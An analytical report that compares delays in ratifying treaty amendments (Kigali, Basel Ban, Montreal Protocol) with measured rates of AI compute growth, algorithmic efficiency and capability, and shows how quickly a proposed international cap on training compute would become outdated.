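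Laurens and colleagues studied 371 environmental agreements, one of the largest samples, but they measured how often parties adapt a treaty, not how long the changes take to enter into force. They used event history analysis, a group of methods (including Kaplan-Meier) that estimate how likely an event is at each point in time. Parties adapted agreements more often when fewer signatories than expected had ratified, when more outside states had joined, and when the agreement had strong institutions or provisions that anticipated change.

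The result for low ratification suggests that slow ratification can lead to amendments as well as delay them. For example, China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it offered developing countries no financial or technical help, and the London Amendment then provided a fund for such help.

### Causes in the text and causes in politics

Some causes of delay are written into the treaty. A waiting period or fixed starting date is the easiest to measure, and accounts for half of Kigali's delay and one per cent of the Basel Ban's.

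The effect of the ratification threshold is harder to assess. The seven amendments that needed twenty ratifications have a median delay of 2.2 years and a range of 1.5 to 2.6. The seventeen that needed ratification by two thirds or three quarters of the parties have a median delay of 13 years and a range of 2 to 30, with four still pending. The example of the ten countries shows how a threshold could produce this difference.

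But the threshold probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The seven quick amendments belong to just two treaties, and the Montreal Protocol had unusually broad support and money for poorer countries. Negotiators also choose thresholds to suit the subject. *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo 2014), an undergraduate paper that classifies 74 treaties, argues that governments set stricter thresholds where they fear that others will benefit without contributing. Only one of its 21 human rights treaties made entry into force depend on particular states or groups of states. If governments set stricter thresholds where cooperation is already difficult, that difficulty would cause some of the delay that seems to come from the threshold.

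*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) argues that minimum participation rules can help ratification, because governments often hold back when they are unsure whether others will cooperate. A rule that delays entry into force could therefore also lead some governments to ratify that otherwise would not have. The strength of this effect is unclear. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), which tests such rules in economic experiments, describes them as nearly universal in environmental treaties but little understood.

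Amendments made under the same rule give better evidence about causes outside the treaty text. All five IAEA amendments needed acceptance by two thirds of the members, yet three took five years or less and two have been pending for more than 25. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe required every party's consent to both of its changes, but one took under a year and the other never entered into force. The threshold can't explain these contrasts, although the IAEA's growing membership has made its threshold harder to reach. Most of the remaining difference must come from the amendments' content and the politics of the time.

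"Politics" covers at least three different problems. The revised European treaty met open opposition, US ratification of the nuclear material amendment had to wait for legislation, and the IAEA's budget amendment seems to have lost its purpose. The depositary's records don't distinguish between these problems because they list only the dates of ratifications, not why other states haven't ratified.

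Statistical studies can't fully explain the spread in delays. *Environmental ratification moves* concludes that looking for a single cause of a country's decision is rarely useful, because many of the relevant facts are undocumented or secret. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the ratification gap to domestic politics, but they rely on earlier research and individual cases because their own data could not test that explanation.

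Better records would help explain the delays. The International Labour Organization's constitution requires members to put each new labour convention before their legislature or other competent authority, normally within a year, and to report that they have done so. If other treaties required the same for amendments, researchers could at least distinguish governments that never asked their parliaments from those whose parliaments had not yet agreed.

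## Measured growth in training compute, algorithmic efficiency and capability

Amendment delays are measured in years, so comparing them with AI progress requires annual rates of change. The table gives three kinds of rate: how fast developers increase the training compute for their largest models, how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, and how fast the best models improve.

| Quantity | Rate to use | Plausible range | Period measured |
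|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5x a year (doubling every 5.2 months) | 4x to 6x | Since 2020 |
| Training compute needed for a fixed capability | Falls 6x a year | 2x to 50x | Models up to 2025 |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 14 points a year | About 11 to 17 | September 2024 to June 2026 |
| Time horizon of the best models | Doubles every 4 months | 3 to 6.5 months | 2019 to early 2026 |

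The compute rate is the most reliable of the four, although there is little evidence for 2026. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ so much that choosing a single figure is partly a matter of convention. The capability rates fit recent models well, but their units are hard to interpret.

### Training compute: 5x a year

The main source is *Trends in AI* (2026), a page by the research institute Epoch AI, updated on 5 November 2026. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. An Epoch AI summary of findings gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4x to 6x a year. Compounded over five years, that range becomes about 1,000-fold to 7,800-fold.

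Epoch AI counts a language model as "frontier" if it was among the five largest by training compute at its release. Researchers estimate each frontier model's compute, plot its logarithm against release date and fit a straight line, whose slope is the growth rate. Limiting the set to the top five excludes the many small models that developers release for cheap everyday use, which would otherwise pull the trend down.

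Other samples give similar results. Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4x a year for notable AI models since 2010, including systems for vision, speech and games. A 2024 Epoch AI report examined four samples and recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary. A cruder check compares only two models that held the record for training compute. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and training xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took about 5 × 10^26. That is a 1,600-fold increase in just over five years, or 4.2x a year, which is within the interval but near the bottom.

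The evidence is weakest for the most recent part of the trend. Epoch AI's summary of findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although developers have released dozens of models since. The leading companies rarely publish their training compute, and outsiders can estimate it only when they know enough about the model or the hardware. If the largest run had grown by 5x a year since Grok 4, it would have reached roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but no published estimate confirms a run of that size.

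The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a realistic level for training, the site could finish a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in under three months.

It is unclear whether anyone has done this. A 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argued that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it had concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Anson Ho wrote in the Epoch AI newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The 5x rate therefore describes 2020 to mid-2025 well but is an extrapolation after that.

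### Why compute growth may slow

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, buying better ones and running them for longer. Epoch AI found that chip utilization grew only about 1.1x a year among the 22 models with data.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. According to Epoch, spending on training grows 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x. Together these give 5.2x annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate. To stay on the trend, a developer that spent $100 million on a training run would have to spend more than $50 billion on one five years later.

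Longer training runs will probably soon stop contributing to growth in training compute. Epoch AI found, from 38 models, that the duration of frontier training runs had grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Chips and algorithms improve during a run, so a competitor who starts later can finish first, or finish at the same time with a better model. Epoch estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier developers will reach this limit around 2027 (90 per cent interval: 2025 to 2029).

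If training duration then stays constant and nothing else changes, compute growth falls from 5x to about 3.6x a year. The fall could be larger, because Epoch also attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer training. Removing a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale would leave 2.9x a year. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster.

Growth in training compute depends on how many chips there are. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

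Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if the largest runs use a growing share of the world's chips. If runs stop getting longer, 5x annual growth in compute requires 5x as much computing power each year, and the largest run's share of the world's chips has to double annually. This can't continue for long, because developers also need chips for experiments and to serve customers.

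Individual sites have grown faster than the total supply. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. The next known increase is smaller. Meta's Hyperion site should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about two and a half times that of Colossus 2.

Epoch nevertheless expects the trends behind the growth in compute to continue through 2030. Growth of 5x a year is a reasonable assumption for a delay as short as Kigali's, but not for one as long as the Basel Ban's. A slower case of 2.5x a year, in line with the chip supply, is also worth calculating, because after ten years the two rates give compute estimates that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

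### Algorithmic efficiency: what each estimate holds fixed

To estimate algorithmic efficiency, researchers must work out how much compute a developer would have needed with older methods. They differ in which capability they hold fixed, which training compute they count and which models they compare.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and others, 2024). Ho and a different team, including Denain, later combined many tests into one score, a broader measure of capability, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined how quickly later models reach a level that others have already attained. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments instead of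 relying on published models.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Models | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Accuracy in predicting text | 2012 to 2023 | 3x a year | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | Up to 2025 | 6x a year | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Score on a commercial capability index | 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x a year | 2x to 200x |
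| Gundlach and colleagues | Accuracy in predicting text | Methods of 2012 to 2023 | 2.1x a year | Not stated |
| Cost of running open models | Benchmark score | Recent models | 3x a year | Not stated |

The 2024 figure is now mainly of historical interest. Its data end in 2023, before the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. It also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

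The figure also has a statistical weakness, because it assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Some have better algorithms and data, and if they also have the most compute, a statistical model can't easily separate the two advantages. In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that correcting for this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce it from 3x a year to about 1.1x.

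### How the 6x estimate works

Ho and colleagues first put 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). They estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. This method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as scores from other models link the benchmarks.

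They then assumed that capability depends on training compute as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The number k measures how much capability rises with more compute when the methods stay the same, and b measures how good those methods are. Algorithmic progress is an increase in b.

The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same yearly gain in capability through compute alone would have required multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

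Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in k have large effects on the estimate. The estimate is 4x a year using only Llama 2, 5x using only Llama and 20x using only Llama 3.1. Extra compute raised capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but had no strong reason to exclude it. With each family's statistical error included, the estimates range from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

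Despite this, 6x is the best single figure to use here because it measures general capability rather than text prediction and includes recent models. It also excludes distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model. Distilled models seem to need little compute because their totals leave out the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation alone can't advance the frontier.

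### Catching up with an existing capability

Scher's higher figures instead measure how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score fell. For each of several scores on an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, he listed the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through their compute over time. The median decline was 16x a year. The average, weighted by how much he trusted each score level, was about 60x a year, which means the compute needed halved about every two months.

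This method could overstate progress if the first developer to reach a score used far more compute than necessary, because the next efficiently trained model would look like a breakthrough. Critics suspected that this had happened with a handful of models, including Grok 3. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher repeated the analysis without those models and found progress of 44x a year. Three of the score levels that had never included them also showed progress of 17x to 26x a year.

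The reply addresses those particular models but not the small number of models behind each line. In an extreme example from Ho's newsletter, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Sustained for a year, a fivefold monthly gain would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, which is implausible. Scher expects a gain of about 20x over the next year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure lies between 2x and 200x.

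Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier because later developers know that the goal is attainable and can often learn from the leader's model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT while needing 3 per cent of its training compute. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a treaty limit meant to stop others from reproducing a known dangerous model.

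Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also catching up with closed ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, in October 2026 the best open-weight model performed as well in tests of cyber capability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

### The cost of running a model

Falling prices for AI services partly reflect algorithmic progress, but they also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the level. Among open models, where competition distorts prices less, the gain is about 3x a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

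The match with the 2024 training figure is a coincidence. This figure measures how efficiently a finished model answers questions, whereas the 2024 figure measures how efficiently a developer can train one. The two can move in opposite directions, since a developer can save compute in training by having the model do more computation each time someone uses it. A limit on training compute therefore needs to be based on a figure for training efficiency.

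### How much of the gain is real, and where it comes from

After considering all the estimates, Ho gives a personal guess of 10x a year in the newsletter, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x. This is higher than the 6x estimate because it is meant to cover all training, including the later stages that have improved most since 2024. Public data on those stages is so poor that nobody has measured their progress properly. The table at the start of this section uses Ho's upper and lower limits.

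Simple comparisons support at least the lower half of that interval. OpenAI trained its small open model gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about as much compute as it had used for GPT-3 five years earlier, and the newer model scored much higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. That implies progress of 2x to 5x a year. But 10x a year would mean that developers became a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models have broadly similar designs, and Ho doubts that changes in algorithms alone could explain a gain that large.

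Better training data probably explains part of it. Developers used to train on raw web text, but they now filter it heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. They also spend billions of dollars on data. Targeted data can also inflate the estimates, because a model may improve more on the benchmarks than on real work. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, since models seem to carry over some of what they learn.

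### Whether efficiency depends on time or on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that much of the improvement in algorithmic efficiency depends on how much compute developers use, whereas most estimates treat it as a function of time.

They first tested the methods that developers had adopted over the previous decade by removing them one at a time from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Combined, they gave a 7.9x gain over the old design, less than the 21.7x expected from multiplying the separate gains. All the gains in these small experiments were far below the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 paper had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

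They then trained two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, which reads text one step at a time and was standard until about 2017, and the Transformer, which is behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

A single invention can therefore produce efficiency gains for years afterwards. Each larger training run benefits more from the Transformer than the previous one did, and a researcher who plots efficiency against time sees steady progress even if nobody has invented anything new. Extrapolated to the compute that developers typically used in 2023, the switch to the Transformer is worth about 350x. A better balance between model size and quantity of data adds 3.7x, and all the other methods together add 2.6x. The total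 is 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. (Ho's newsletter quotes an earlier version of the paper, which gave 2.23x.)

The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large models that use "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of the model processes each word. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but the growth rate is zero when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because they are twice as efficient as the Transformer at every size.

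If this is right, developers with little compute have gained much less than the headline figures would imply. At 10^16 FLOP, tiny by current standards, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress. A treaty cap that held training compute down might therefore lose its effect more slowly than past rates of algorithmic progress imply.

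The experiments are too small to settle the question. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and the figures for 2023 extrapolate the curves to thousands of times more compute than the experiments used. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or consider methods from after 2023. Their finding also fits poorly with the past two years. If capabilities improved while training compute barely grew, scale can't be the cause, and better data and later-stage training are more likely causes.

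### The possibility of faster progress

People have done most AI research so far. If AI systems take over more of it, efficiency could improve faster than any of these rates. Economists summarise this possibility with a number r, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is greater than 1, each improvement produces enough additional research to bring the next one sooner, and progress accelerates, whereas if r is less than 1, the process fades.

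Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above it. Most assume that past progress was 3x a year, and a higher past rate would raise them. But if much of that progress came from scale, research effort contributed less and r is lower. Ho leans towards thinking that limited compute would prevent a runaway acceleration, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. A separate report in Epoch AI's collection argues that the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI workers could also hold progress back. Historical rates cannot account for the possibility of a runaway acceleration, which matters more the longer an amendment takes to enter into force.

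### Capability: 14 index points a year

The Epoch Capabilities Index converts the capability scale from the Rosetta Stone paper to more convenient units and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI calculated this by fitting a line through the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on release, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. A similar line through the record-setting models without reasoning, from March 2023 to February 2025, rises by 6 points a year.

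Epoch's trend line, based on data from 1 September 2026, predicted a best score of between 165 and 166 for that month. In a small test of the trend, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released soon afterwards, scored 166.

The rate is probably uncertain by about a fifth in either direction, the size of the 95 per cent interval that Ho and colleagues gave for an earlier version of the trend. Applying that to 14 points gives the range of 11 to 17. They also found that capability rose by 0.55 of their units a year. Better algorithms would have supplied about 0.3 of that even if training compute had stayed constant, and compute growth of 5x a year supplies about 0.27. The two add up to roughly the total because they attribute to algorithms whatever compute does not explain.

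A single figure does not show differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on a version of the index for mathematics but 164 on one for software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the average rate. A new capability may also appear suddenly even if the index rises smoothly, because a model that gains a few points may begin to pass tests it used to fail.

### Whether progress has accelerated

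An average over a longer period would have been lower than 14 points. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Such accelerations are easy to detect by mistake. When Ho and colleagues tested their own detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the data available at a given date and checking which best predicted the performance of models released in the next six months. A pair of lines best described the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, with progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for earlier ones. The fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, though it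 had only about a year of data from before the change.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those fields, so developers can train models at enormous scale by rewarding correct answers. Progress may be slower where answers are hard to check. Anyone drafting a rule about a particular danger, such as AI help with biological weapons, would need evidence about that capability, not just the general index.

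### Time horizons and the limits of the test

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Its doubling time depends heavily on the starting date.

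| Starting date | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The correction should lengthen the last doubling time by only a few days. But that doubling time is the easiest to distort, because it is based on the shortest period and the fewest models. The doubling time in the middle row, a little over four months, is a better basis for comparison.

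The ECI gives a similar result. Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons (R² of 0.85). By their formula, a gain of 14 ECI points a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months.

The strongest models now exceed the range that METR's test can measure reliably. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, a few months later, at 16 hours or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

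To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If the model completes nearly all the tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long, and success or failure on a few of the hardest tasks can change the estimate greatly. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they take a lot of work to prepare, because someone has to spend a month doing a task to establish that it takes a skilled person a month.

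## Converting a delay into AI progress

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year compounds. If g is the yearly factor and T is the delay in years, the growth over the whole delay is

growth = g^T

If compute grows 5x a year, it grows 25-fold in two years and about 2.2-fold (√5) in six months. A quantity with doubling time d grows by a factor of 2^(T ÷ d) over a delay T. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, so its gain over a delay is that number multiplied by the delay in years.

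### Kigali's 2.2 years

The Kigali Amendment took 808 days from adoption to entry into force, so T is 2.212 years. The table shows the formula's results for the rates measured in recent years.

| Quantity | Yearly rate | Change over 808 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 5x (range 4x to 6x) | 35x (21x to 53x) |
| Training compute, if it grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5x | 7.6x |
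| Compute needed for a fixed capability, low estimate | Falls 3x | Falls 11x |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability, central estimate | Falls 6x | Falls 53x |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability, high estimate | Falls 60x | Falls about 8,600x |
| Best ECI score | 14 points (11 to 17) | 31 points (24 to 38) |
| Time horizon of the best models | Doubles every 4 months (3 to 6.5) | 100x (17x to 460x) |

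The 35-fold rise in compute is physically plausible over that time. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. A developer could therefore start building one on the day states adopt an amendment and be training models there before the amendment enters into force.

The uncertainty is mainly in algorithmic efficiency. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also gives a range of 3x to 60x a year. The two ends are 20-fold apart after one year and about 750-fold apart after a delay as long as the Kigali Amendment's, because the gap compounds. For training compute, the gap is only 2.5-fold.

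### Why the formula fails for the Basel Ban

The Basel Ban took 24.2 years to enter into force, and over that time the formula gives an increase in training compute by a factor of about 8 × 10^16. Multiplying the compute used for Grok 4, the largest training run with a published estimate, by that factor gives 4 × 10^43 FLOP. A run of that size would take Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

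The formula works no better for efficiency. If efficiency improves 6x a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 150,000 FLOP to stay equally strict, which is less than a model with a million parameters needs to process one word.

An exponential trend needs inputs that also grow exponentially, and those inputs are limited. If spending kept growing 3.5x a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost more than the world's annual output in about eleven years, less than half the time the Basel amendment took to enter into force.

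Errors in the rate also compound over long delays. The difference between 4x and 6x a year hardly matters over two years, but over twenty-four it becomes a factor of 18,000. Nobody has observed these trends for nearly that long. The 5x rate describes language models since 2020, so applying it to Basel's delay means extending it over a period four times as long as the record.

The Doha Amendment took eight years to enter into force, which is too long for the formula to give reliable figures. At the central rates, compute would increase 430,000-fold in that time and efficiency nearly two-million-fold. For delays this long, the formula supports only the qualitative conclusion that a number in the text will probably be badly out of date by the time it becomes law. Negotiators can't use the formula to work out what the number should have been.

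### A check against the recent past

For delays of about two years, the method's results can be compared with actual AI progress. An amendment adopted on 17 June 2024 that took 808 days to enter into force would have done so on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-4o led the ECI at the start of that period with a score of 128.8, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook it three days later. GPT-6 Astra led at the end with 166 or 167, depending on the edition of Epoch AI's tables. The best score therefore rose by 37 or 38 points, more than the 31 that the formula gives. Most of the extra gain came early, when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. One of them, o1-mini, scored almost 8 points above GPT-4o.

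That comparison makes the method look more accurate than it would have been in practice, because the 14-point rate comes from the same period and negotiators in June 2024 could not have known it. The models they could observe did not yet use reasoning, and the best scores among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. Extrapolating that rate would have given a forecast of about 142 for September 2026, which is about 24 points too low. At the current pace, 24 points is about a year and eight months of progress.

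The formula converts a delay correctly only if the rate stays constant, and in this example the rate changed within three months of the hypothetical adoption date. The result was an underestimate, but in another case it could be an overestimate, for example if chip supply slows the growth of compute.

### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

No AI agreement with a compute cap is in force, but researchers have drafted one in detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China to postpone the development of AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need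 neither.

These limits are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have stopped both. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They also expect that models trained at the limit will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time the agreement takes effect.

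By this formula, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 9 × 10^22, 2 × 10^22 or 10^20, depending on the rate of progress, for the ban to keep its original effect after a wait as long as the Kigali Amendment's.

Rearranging the formula gives the time until a threshold is wrong by a chosen factor M:

T = ln(M) ÷ ln(g)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Ban after 808 days (FLOP) | Monitoring line after 808 days (FLOP) | Off by 2x after | Off by 10x after | Off by 100x after |
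|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3x | 9 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^20 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6x | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^20 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60x | 10^20 | 10^18 | 2 months | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The last column matters because the draft's two limits are a factor of 100 apart. Once efficiency has improved 100-fold, a developer can train the kind of model that the ban was meant to stop with less than 10^22 FLOP, without having to tell anyone. This happens about four months after a Kigali-length wait ends at the central rate, and halfway through the wait at the highest rate.

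The ban itself would quickly become outdated. For example, a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 could be trained with under 10^24 FLOP after a fourfold efficiency gain, which takes 15, 9 or 4 months at the three rates. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so even the longest of those periods had passed by late 2026.

Efficiency also affects the draft's rules on hardware. The draft would let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that, the cluster would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The limit is set so that a training run of this size would take impractically long.

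After 808 days of progress at the central rate, however, the same cluster could match a 10^24 FLOP model in about five weeks. It would take five months at the low rate and five hours at the high rate. States would then have to monitor much smaller clusters as well as lower the ban's threshold. Barnett argues that if efficiency kept improving, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

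The small-cluster figures are probably too pessimistic, because they are based on the assumption that efficiency improves as much for small training runs as for large ones. In experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that it improves less for small runs.

Negotiators could try to correct for the delay by adopting a lower limit. If they expected a delay of 808 days and progress of 6x a year, they would write 2 × 10^22 instead of 10^24. When the ban entered into force, it would be nearly five times stricter than they intended if progress had turned out to be 3x a year, or about 160 times too lax if it had been 60x.

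### How an agreement would change the rates

All these calculations use rates from a world without a cap. Whether that is right depends on what states are waiting for.

Until the original agreement enters into force, nothing limits developers, so current growth rates are a fair starting point. Growth might even speed up. Barnett suggests that governments expecting a global ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and developers would have a similar reason to finish their largest training runs early.

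If the agreement is in force, its existing cap still applies while states wait to lower it. No lawful training run exceeds 10^24 FLOP, so the 35-fold increase in the compute of the largest runs doesn't happen. Only efficiency gains continue to weaken the cap, and they may come more slowly than before.

How much AI progress would slow if training runs stopped growing depends on where efficiency gains come from. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Without larger runs, only smaller improvements that help equally at any size would remain. Together, these raised efficiency 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9 per cent a year.

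| Efficiency growth while the cap applies | Yearly factor | Gain over 808 days | Ban needed (FLOP) | Off by 10x after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same as now | 6x | 53x | 2 × 10^22 | 1.3 years |
| Half as fast on a logarithmic scale | 2.4x | 7.3x | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| Only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09x | 1.2x | 8 × 10^23 | 26 years |

In the last case, even if an amendment took as long as the Basel Ban, training efficiency would grow by no more than a factor of ten under the old cap. But this case is extreme. It assumes no new invention as important as the Transformer, which would make training more efficient even at a fixed scale, and it leaves out most gains from better data and later-stage training. The middle row is only an illustration, because nobody has measured efficiency growth under a binding cap.

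A cap on training compute could also redirect effort instead of reducing it. Companies that could no longer build larger models would still have their researchers and chips, and would compete mainly by getting more capability out of permitted training runs. They could also let models run for longer on each task. Barnett treats this as a separate route to more capable systems, and the cap would not affect it directly.

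MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as training. If the restriction worked perfectly, the yearly factor would be 1 and the cap would never need lowering. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI progress "for more than a few months". This fits the table of thresholds, where a cap is off by a factor of two within eight months at all three rates.

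Research is harder to monitor than data centres. One method is to track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly, but researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and governments may refuse inspectors access to classified programmes. Few people can currently advance the most capable models, which helps because a government would struggle to recruit them in secret.

AI systems that do research would undermine this approach, because there would be no researcher to interview. The regime Barnett describes bans large training runs but lets people keep using existing models. If some of those models could already automate AI research when the agreement entered into force, they could improve training methods without anyone breaking the ban. The length of the delay would then affect the rate of progress afterwards, because a later start leaves more capable models in use.

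### Why more compute does not mean proportionally more danger

Multiplying the 35-fold increase in compute by the 53-fold gain in efficiency gives about 1,850. A developer at the end of Kigali's wait could train a model that would have taken about 1,850 times the compute of the largest run at the start. The model would not be 1,850 times as capable, let alone as dangerous, because capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. The same period therefore adds only 31 points to the ECI, about one and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

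Danger does not necessarily rise in proportion to the index either. Suppose a harmful project takes fifty steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the project in about one attempt out of 200. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds in about three attempts out of five. A modest improvement in reliability would turn a negligible threat into a serious one, while further improvements would add much less.

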